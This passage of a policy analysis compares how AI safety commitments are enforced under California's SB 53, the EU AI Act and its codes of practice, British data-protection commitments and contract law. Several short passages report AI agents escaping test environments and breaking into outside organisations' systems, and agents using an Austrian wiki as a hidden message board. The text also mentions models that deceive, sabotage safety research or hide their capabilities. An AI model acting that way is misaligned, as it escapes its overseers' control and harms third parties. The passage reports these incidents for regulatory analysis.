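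The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

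OpenAI answered that the group had misread the clause. It said a high cybersecurity rating triggers the safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, while the Midas Project held that the rating is enough by itself. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and said the clause didn't look ambiguous to him.

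OpenAI also needed to be right that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It based this claim on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This casts doubt on OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't disprove it, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of a company's threshold.

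Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta's November suit against OpenAI is about other conduct and relies on older statutes.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". SB 53 does set a low floor, since OpenAI could have removed the doubt about its compliance by rewriting one sentence of its document before the release, and the law would have required it only to publish a justification.

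### Who decides what a framework means

If the Midas Project is right about the clause, OpenAI violated SB 53 on the day it released the model without the safeguards, even if it honestly read the clause differently. OpenAI did nothing wrong if it is right about both the clause and the model. It may also have changed the framework in the safety report while claiming to explain it. In that case, OpenAI owed the public a revised framework and a justification within 30 days, and a passage in a report about one model might not be enough.

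Only a court can settle this, and only if the attorney general sues. The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to issue a binding interpretation of a company's framework. Until the attorney general brings a case, OpenAI can keep applying its own reading, even if that reading is weak.

If the question reached a judge, the usual rules for ambiguous texts would favour different sides. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, which would help the Midas Project. When a law imposes a penalty, courts have traditionally resolved real doubt in the defendant's favour, which would help OpenAI. Each side could cite one of these rules because a safety framework is a private document, but breaking it carries a legal penalty.

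The contract rule seems fairer here, because OpenAI chose the words and could easily have fixed them, while outsiders had only the published text. The law ties the penalty to severity, so the penalty can still be small if the mistake was honest. A company deserves less sympathy if it adopts a convenient interpretation a week before a launch than if it wrote that interpretation down a year earlier.

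New York's new office could make such disputes rarer, for example by requiring a company that finds its own framework unclear to publish its interpretation before releasing a model. Nobody has yet tested whether the office's rulemaking powers allow this.

### Who would check

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects the state to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Codex dispute supports this, because the Midas Project could complain only after OpenAI had announced the high rating. If OpenAI had quietly rated the model one category lower, outsiders would have had much less evidence for a complaint.

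Illinois's yearly audits should help, since companies must give the auditor access to all the materials it needs. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no other American AI law requires an outside audit. That remained true after California acted in September.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, California's law on audit standards, on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By the start of 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in the risks of AI systems. These auditors must not be controlled by the companies they assess. The companies can pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result.

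These auditors could check whether a company follows its framework. SB 813 covers audits of internal controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", and SB 53 is a state law that requires companies to follow their frameworks. If Tarn promises in its framework to run a test for biological weapons, SB 813 seems to cover an audit of whether Tarn has the staff and procedures to run that test.

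But Tarn doesn't have to hire an auditor, because the law expressly makes audits optional. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the scheme "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The designated auditors must send the state an annual report on their methods and finances, but the law doesn't require them to publish what they found at a particular company.

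An earlier draft of the bill included a state commission that would write standards for AI audits, including for checking whether a company had "adhered to appropriate internal safety standards and protocols" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Legislators removed the commission and its standards in August. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the change.

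A companion law will make the audits that do happen more trustworthy. From 2029, only registered auditors can sell these audits in California (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They can't audit a company if a financial or business interest would impair their independence, and members of the public can report them for misconduct. Demand for auditors may be high, since Illinois requires audits and the six signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised them. SB 813 also gives companies a small incentive to be audited. If someone harmed by an AI system sues, the court can consider the fact that the company had an audit, although this doesn't decide the case.

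A New York bill from May 2026 comes closer to what was needed in the Codex dispute. An outside verifier would report every year on whether a company had followed its framework, and on any public statements that the findings contradicted (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would also identify where the framework needs "additional clarity and detail". It would publish a summary within 60 days, and the attorney general could read the full report. Before the dispute arose, a verifier reviewing OpenAI's framework in 2025 might have asked what triggers the safeguards.

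### Writing a weak framework, or weakening a strong one

A company that writes its own rules can write easy ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that a 2025 draft of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the final law doesn't either. Tarn could set its danger threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it and still comply fully, while a more careful rival could be fined for missing one of forty demanding promises. The law also allows companies to make their frameworks vaguer, though whether they have done so is a separate question.

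The law puts some limits on what a company can write in its framework. The state could fine a company whose framework skipped one of the ten required topics. The law also bans misleading statements. If Tarn called its threshold cautious, but its emails showed that it had picked the number so that nothing would cross it, the attorney general could argue that Tarn had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

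A company might also start with a strong framework and weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose Tarn's framework promises outside testing before every release. The tests are running late, so Tarn deletes the promise on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. It has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, and by then customers have been using the model for four weeks.

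SB 53 doesn't specify which version binds Tarn in the meantime. Tarn would say it complied with its framework as it stood on 2 March. The attorney general could answer that the law requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, so the old promise bound Tarn until it posted the new version on its website. The attorney general's reading is better, because otherwise a company could escape any promise with an internal memo the night before a launch. But no court has ruled on the question.

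Tarn couldn't hide everything for those four weeks, because it would have to disclose in its release report on 2 March how far outsiders had been involved in assessing the model. An attentive reader could compare that with the framework still on its website and ask what had happened.

Supporters of these laws reply that the public can see when a company weakens its framework. This is an improvement on a bare pledge, which a company can abandon without telling anyone. Journalists can compare the old and new versions, and the company's reasons for the change have to be honest. If Tarn dropped outside testing to save six weeks, it can't claim that the tests had become scientifically useless.

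The requirement to justify material changes also has limits. The law sets no standard for a good justification, so "our competitors don't do this" would be enough if it were true. The company also decides first whether a change is material, and if it considers the change a clarification, it will publish no justification. The law works fairly well to prevent companies from weakening their frameworks secretly, but it does little to stop them from doing so openly, and the public must then rely on the company's concern for its reputation.

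California could close part of the gap by requiring the notice 30 days before a weaker framework takes effect, with an exception for emergencies. Tarn would then have to wait for either the tests or the end of the notice period, so it would lose most of the benefit of deleting the promise. Companies could still tighten their frameworks immediately.

Another New York bill, according to the State Senate text, would address weak frameworks by having the new office set minimum standards for them by July 2028. This would stop Tarn from choosing an absurd threshold, but officials would have to decide which thresholds are absurd, and the state would help write every framework. The approach would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

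At least one company wants the law to go much further. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency". He compared powerful models to aircraft and called for mandatory outside tests and a power to block the release of models that fail. Under SB 53, a company can release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as its framework allows the release.

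### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident fell outside the state's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most categories of reportable incident involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

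The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development. The statute itself would impose these duties, so a developer would have to monitor its models even if its framework never mentioned monitoring.

Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs and young ones often can't.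 SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which weakens the objection. It would be stronger if California extended the new duties to smaller companies.

Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request for regulation but found its talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved while the bill was pending. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, complained that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider thought the request let OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking.

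The amendment is probably a good idea, whatever OpenAI's motives, since the July break-in happened before any release. But OpenAI could have bound itself without an amendment by adding a firm promise of monitoring to its Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 would have obliged it to keep that promise. When it made the request, it had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California refused. The best argument for asking the legislature is that a promise in OpenAI's framework would leave its competitors free to skip the expense of monitoring.

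The legislators behind the three state laws also wanted something faster than legislation. In Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they urged the leading companies to agree among themselves to slow the development of more powerful models, with outside verification. The framework laws don't assure a company that its rivals will slow down too, unless all of them have committed to doing so in their frameworks.

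### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override state laws such as SB 53 by passing a federal law that conflicts with them. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter for companies that sell models to the military.

President Trump tried to restrain state regulation of AI with an executive order in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes several ways the order proposed to counter laws like New York's, including through the Federal Trade Commission. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so his administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass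 a statute that overrides it.

Congress had not passed such a law by September 2026, when MLex (2026) reported that federal legislation was still stalled. California Governor Gavin Newsom and the big AI companies were asking for national standards. Two members of Congress, one from each party, had circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, the draft would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, so a federal law could be stricter than California's on auditing.

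OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws until these become the national standard. Calvin replied that this sounds like ordinary federalism. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, hoped for a national law with mandatory safety standards in early 2027, after a new Congress takes office.

SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rule also violates California's law. OpenAI's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) had asked Newsom for a broader provision that would let companies satisfy state law through federal and international frameworks.

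If Congress replaced the state laws with its own framework requirement and let the states help enforce it, companies would have much the same obligations as they do now. If it only struck down the state laws, every American framework would become voluntary again, and a company that ignored its own would mainly risk claims that it had deceived its customers or investors.

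## Codes that a regulator supervises

California holds each company to a framework the company wrote itself, so a company that sets low standards can comply easily. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes the same basic duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and a code describes one way of meeting them. A company that refuses to sign the code still has these duties.

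Supporters of this approach want to keep the flexibility of a code without relying on companies to follow it voluntarily. A signatory that ignores the code has to answer to a regulator, which doesn't need to find a customer the company misled.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The European Commission, the EU's executive, sets out the duties in its guidance on the Act. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models. Developers must document how they built and tested a model and give that documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of the documentation duties.

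Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find faults, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models and the machines they run on.

These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't specify how many days make a delay undue. The code is more specific. A signatory whose model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach is to send the AI Office a first report within five days of finding out. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duty to report, but it must decide how soon to do so and may have to defend that decision afterwards.

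Article 56 provides for the code. Thirteen independent experts drafted it in a process with more than 1,400 participants, according to a European Commission Q&A page. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. The Commission and a board of representatives from EU countries then confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

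### What a signature does

A company signs the code by emailing a form to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for the signature of someone with "sufficient authority to bind the provider", such as a senior executive, but it describes signatories as signalling "their intent to adhere". The Commission's question-and-answer page states that the code "does not impose obligations". A signatory can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the code, each company decides whether to sign the new version.

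The senior signature is still useful. If Tarn later ignores the code, its executives can't blame a junior policy officer who signed without asking them. Investigators can also question the senior signatory about what the company intended.

Signing simplifies Tarn's dealings with the regulator. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, so Tarn knows in advance what the AI Office will ask about. If Tarn doesn't sign, it must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act. In its guidance on signing, the Commission suggests doing this with a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with the code's. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

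Signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines, as PYMNTS quotes them, rule out a "presumption of conformity with the AI Act", although a legal commentary on Mondaq told companies that signatories should enjoy a "presumption of compliance". The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for companies that follow official European technical standards. Tarn could therefore carry out every measure in the code and still have to answer to the AI Office if its model looked dangerous.

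Signatories can also take questions about wording to the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office where companies discuss how to apply the code (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, only a court could settle what OpenAI's own clause meant. Tarn could ask the taskforce before a release whether a planned test is enough. The taskforce has to meet only once a year, and its answer would not be final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But a company that asked early and followed the advice would be hard to accuse of bad faith.

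### What a signatory risks

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine, and each requires the company to have acted intentionally or negligently:

- It broke the Act's rules.
- It failed to answer a request for information or documents, or gave an answer that was incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
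- It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested under Article 93.
- It refused to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Suppose Tarn signs the code and then skips a measure calling for outside evaluators. If its own staff carry out an equally rigorous evaluation, Tarn has broken its commitment but may not have broken the law, because Article 55 requires an evaluation but not an outside evaluator. Tarn would have to justify its method to the AI Office, much as a non-signatory would. If nobody evaluated the model properly, Tarn has broken Article 55 and can be fined, as can a rival that did the same without signing the code.

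Signing in bad faith isn't on the list of grounds either. But the AI Office can ask Tarn which measures it has carried out, and a false answer is grounds for a fine. This makes quietly skipping some measures much riskier than under a bare pledge, where Tarn could decline to answer a journalist. Tarn's staff can also report possible breaches of the Act through the AI Office's secure whistleblower tool. If Tarn advertises the code to consumers while ignoring it, consumer law may also apply.

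The code affects the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made in a code of practice. It doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Under the guidelines that PYMNTS quotes, the Commission may take them into account "favourably", and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor.

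A reduced fine makes sense for a signatory that carried out most of the code and failed on one point, but much less for a company that signed and did nothing, which would be rewarded for its signature alone. Article 101 does not stop the Commission from counting a broken commitment against a company. Tarn would find it difficult to plead ignorance of a precaution it had told the regulator it would take. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 101, so companies cannot know how much signing would affect a fine.

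The European Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company before imposing a fine. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the company at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. Tarn could appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

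A very large developer might fear the Commission's other powers more than the fine. The Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can also demand deep access to a model for its own tests, including the weights and source code, and require the company to turn off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do. These powers apply equally to companies that didn't sign the code.

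### Making an offered commitment binding

The third paragraph of the Act's *Article 93* comes closest to turning a promise into law. When the AI Office is worried about a model, it can begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any measures. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce that risk. The European Commission can then make those commitments binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

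Suppose Tarn's agents escape from a test and damage another company's systems. Tarn offers to have a person watch every hacking test and to let outside experts inspect its test environment twice a year. Tarn can withdraw the offer until the Commission decides on it. After that, Tarn can't drop the commitments by rewriting a web page, as it could with a promise in its Californian framework. The Commission gets a specific remedy without proving a breach, and Tarn avoids a long investigation and a public finding against it.

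The power covers only measures against systemic risk, so the Commission couldn't use it to settle a dispute about copyright. It also depends on the developer making an offer during the dialogue. The Commission can't make a clause of the code that Tarn signed in 2025 binding under this paragraph unless Tarn offers it. If Tarn offers nothing, the Commission has to request measures under the first paragraph of Article 93. Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern.

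The AI Act also leaves some doubt about what happens if Tarn breaks a binding commitment. The Commission can reopen the case, and it can fine a company for failing to carry out a measure "requested under Article 93". Tarn might argue that the Commission never requested the commitment, because Tarn offered it. This argument looks weak, because the Commission's decision would have turned the offer into an order. But EU competition law avoids the problem by listing a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. In 2013 the Commission used that rule to fine Microsoft €561 million for failing to show millions of Windows users the choice of web browsers it had promised in 2009.

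### Signing one chapter, or none

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright chapter an overreach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation.

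xAI still has to obey Article 53. The Commission's page explains that the company must show compliance on transparency and copyright by "alternative adequate means", so it has lost the code's benefits for those subjects and kept them for safety. Anyone who looks at the list can see which chapter xAI accepted. A company that signed all three chapters and quietly ignored copyright would look better on the list and behave worse.

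Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission denies that the code goes beyond the Act. Meta's models stayed on the European market and the company is still bound by Articles 53 and 55, but it has to explain its own methods of complying with them.

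Signatories also got some leniency in the first year, because the AI Office accepted that nobody could carry out the whole code at once, especially the cybersecurity measures. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission promised that it "will not" treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they hadn't implemented everything immediately, but in its guidance on signing it wrote that the AI Office "will not necessarily" do so. The second wording is fairer to the companies that were trying, because it lets the AI Office distinguish a slow signatory from an insincere one, while the first would also cover a company that signed and then did nothing for a year.

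*EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, warned that this leniency could create a two-tier system that protected only signatories. In practice the difference was small, because the Commission had no power to fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. The leniency ended that same day, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

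### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the office "very cooperative" until then. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that weren't already talking informally with the AI Office, which fits the Commission's promise to ask fewer questions of those that cooperate.

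OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole code, but agents from both companies broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies then voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The topics include whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

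Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exempts the incidents. The Commission can point out that Article 55 requires companies to address risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little meaning if the Act covered nothing a company did before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is plainly outside the laboratory, even if nobody meant it to be.

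If the lawyers are right, the code won't fill the gap. OpenAI might have broken a commitment in the code about keeping its models contained, but the Commission could not fine it for that alone. The Commission has insisted that the code adds no duties to those in the Act.

The Commission's statements have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By early December it was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month, and Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that the decision might slip into January. The pace is partly deliberate. The AI Office prefers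 to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

Supervision has already produced information that an unsupervised pledge would not. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and Cornelißen cites an account that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident in time, but the AI Office can check because it has the report and can demand the internal messages that show when OpenAI found out.

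### OpenAI's account of its own compliance

OpenAI published its own account of how it follows the code just before enforcement began. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on 31 July that the company had matched its work on safety, security and transparency to the code. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, listed some of the measures OpenAI described: tests before release, a network of outsiders who attack its models to find faults, reports on each model called system cards, and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

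OpenAI was doing most of these things before the code existed, which is reasonable because the experts who wrote the code drew on what careful companies already did. But a description of good practices doesn't show that a company has carried out each measure it agreed to. OpenAI also published this account about ten days after it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, when it would have been most useful to tell Europeans how it would stop its next test from escaping.

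Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, which it had begun to do three weeks after they took effect.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The EU has a second code with the same design. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, to label deepfakes, and to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. The code of practice describes how to do the marking and labelling. More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

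Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* points out that the code is voluntary but the duties behind it are mandatory, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI signed, and it reportedly marks files with both a signed record of their origin and a hidden watermark called SynthID. It has extended both marks to audio and plans to cover text later.

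This code has many more signatories than the one on general-purpose models, but more companies are eligible to sign it. Businesses that only use AI to make content can sign this code, whereas only developers can sign the other one, so the larger number isn't evidence that companies prefer it. It is also early to judge whether the signatories are keeping the code, because systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

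Enforcement is likely to be less even. The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Each of the EU's 27 countries had to name a single contact point for its authorities by August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026. A small company that signs the code in a country without a working authority has made something close to an unenforced pledge, while OpenAI, which signed the same code, faces a regulator with staff and powers similar to subpoenas.

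### The disinformation code

The EU had already turned one voluntary code into a supervised one. In 2018 Facebook, Google and Twitter signed a code of practice on disinformation, which platforms and the Commission strengthened in 2022. Twitter withdrew in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible at the time, replied that Twitter still had obligations, meaning those under the Digital Services Act. The act began to apply to the largest platforms that August and requires them to assess and reduce risks, including risks to public debate.

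Twitter, now X, was free to leave the code, and the Commission did not punish it for leaving. But the Commission opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023, partly over its measures against manipulation, and fined it €120 million two years later. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, all of which the Digital Services Act covers directly. By leaving the code, X lost a convenient way to defend itself but was still bound by the law. An AI company that withdrew from the EU code would be in the same position.

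Compliance with the disinformation code is checked more strictly than compliance with the AI code. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to publish the report, with confidential parts removed. Since July 2025, when the disinformation code gained formal status under the Act, auditors have also had to check whether each signatory keeps its commitments under the code. The AI code calls for outside evaluation of some models, but nobody has to audit a signatory's other commitments and publish the result. Tarn's customers therefore would not know whether it had kept those commitments, though the AI Office might.

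Signatories of the disinformation code can choose among its commitments, and audits can cover only the ones a platform subscribes to. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop the fact-checking commitments before the code changed status. A platform may therefore get a clean report because it promised a lot and did it, or because it promised little, so readers need to check which commitments it subscribes to before relying on the auditor's verdict.

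### The British regulator and ten AI developers

A regulator can also obtain promises one company at a time, without a code. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, announced that ten AI developers had changed, or committed to change, how they handle personal data. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that some promised clearer information about the data they use, and others better ways for people to exercise their rights or tougher checks on safeguards.

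Meta and DeepSeek are on this list, though neither signed the EU code. Each had to agree only to changes in its own practices, not to a long text that others had written. They also had less to gain by refusing, since British data protection law already applied to them.

The ICO cannot fine a company just for breaking one of these commitments. If DeepSeek promised a clearer notice about its training data and never published it, the ICO would have to show that the existing notice broke data protection law, for which it can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The promise would still help the ICO, because DeepSeek would be defending a notice that it had agreed to improve. The ICO said it was "monitoring developers' progress against their commitments", a job that nobody had under the White House commitments of 2023.

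The companies could also see that the alternative to voluntary commitments was formal action by the ICO. In the same announcement, the ICO confirmed that it had opened formal investigations into X and xAI over the Grok chatbot and sexualised images. It is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Under British law, a company does not become liable merely by departing from such a code, but courts and the ICO must take it into account where it is relevant. The EU code has a similar legal effect, but the British code will apply without companies having to sign it.

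### Is the European code voluntary in name only?

Critics argue that a code is not really optional if refusing to sign it brings extra questions from a regulator that can impose large fines. William Fry's lawyers thought the final text had become "something far closer to a baseline for proving compliance". There is good evidence for this. The Commission wants non-signatories to compare their methods with the code. Mätzler infers from the first requests that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

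Part of the objection is to the law rather than the code. In Europe, Article 55 would require a company to evaluate its most capable models even if there were no code. The code leaves the choice of method open, so a company that thinks it has a better one can use it and explain why.

Meta is the best test so far of whether the Commission punishes companies for refusing to sign the code. It has refused since July 2025, but it remains on the European market and the Commission has announced no penalty against it. The first formal cases, if they open, will be against two signatories, which also suggests that the Commission is not using enforcement to punish refusal.

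The AI Office has a fair reason to ask a non-signatory more questions at first, because it doesn't know what the company does. That reason mostly disappears once the company has fully explained its methods. If the office kept sending Meta twice as many requests as Google after that, it would be penalizing Meta for refusing to sign.

The objection is also stronger for small companies. A company with forty employees may sign because it can't afford lawyers to write its own case for compliance, as Meta can. If a measure in the code went further than the Act, that company would be accepting a burden the legislature never imposed. The Commission maintains that no measure does. A court might disagree, but a small signatory is unlikely to pay for a legal challenge.

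Article 56 gives one more reason for suspicion, because it allows the Commission to approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union" (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). In EU data protection law, the same phrase extends a code's reach across the EU without forcing anyone to join. The AI Act doesn't define the phrase, and the Commission could reassure companies by confirming that it has the same meaning here.

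The AI Office could do more to keep the code voluntary in practice by publishing examples of alternative methods it has accepted, with trade secrets removed. A small company could then copy a method the office had already accepted. If the office had accepted no alternatives after a few years, the critics would have a much stronger case that the code is not really voluntary.

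## Binding a company by contract, charter or membership rules

The European code works because a statute imposes the duties behind it. Without such a statute, a company can still give an outsider the power to enforce a promise. It can sign a contract, write the promise into its corporate charter, or join an organisation that expels members for breaking its rules. Supporters of this approach think companies can bind themselves without new regulation, as long as they name someone who can act when they break their word.

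Contracts are also easier to enforce across borders than regulations are. A Californian developer and a Japanese bank can agree to take disputes to an arbitrator in Singapore, and courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrator's award. But a reckless company can refuse to sign, so the approach works best on companies that badly want customers, investors or officials to believe them.

### Why a public pledge is usually no contract

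In American and English law, a contract normally requires each side to give or promise the other something in exchange. Its terms must be definite enough for a court to apply, and usually only the parties can sue. According to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025) in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, a plaintiff must show a contract, their own performance or an excuse for not performing, a breach, and resulting harm. A member of the public who sued over the White House commitments of 2023 would struggle on every one of these points, because they gave the companies nothing and probably lost nothing.

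A promise to the public can become a contract if it invites people to do something specific. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill did, and in 1892 the English Court of Appeal made the company pay her. Similarly, if an AI company advertises a $20,000 bug bounty for any flaw that exposes users' conversations, a researcher who finds one and follows the rules can probably sue for the money. But the researcher can't make the company keep the scheme open the following year.

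Under promissory estoppel, American courts sometimes enforce a company's promise even if the company received nothing in return. The company must have had reason to expect that somebody would act on the promise, that person must have done so, and enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. Suppose Tarn promises a small testing firm access to its models for two years, and the firm hires five engineers to do the work. If Tarn cuts off access after three months, the firm has a good claim for the wages it wasted, though a court might not order Tarn to restore access.

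A hospital that chose Tarn because Tarn had signed a code is in a weaker position. Its purchase agreement probably contains a clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement, and the code isn't among them.

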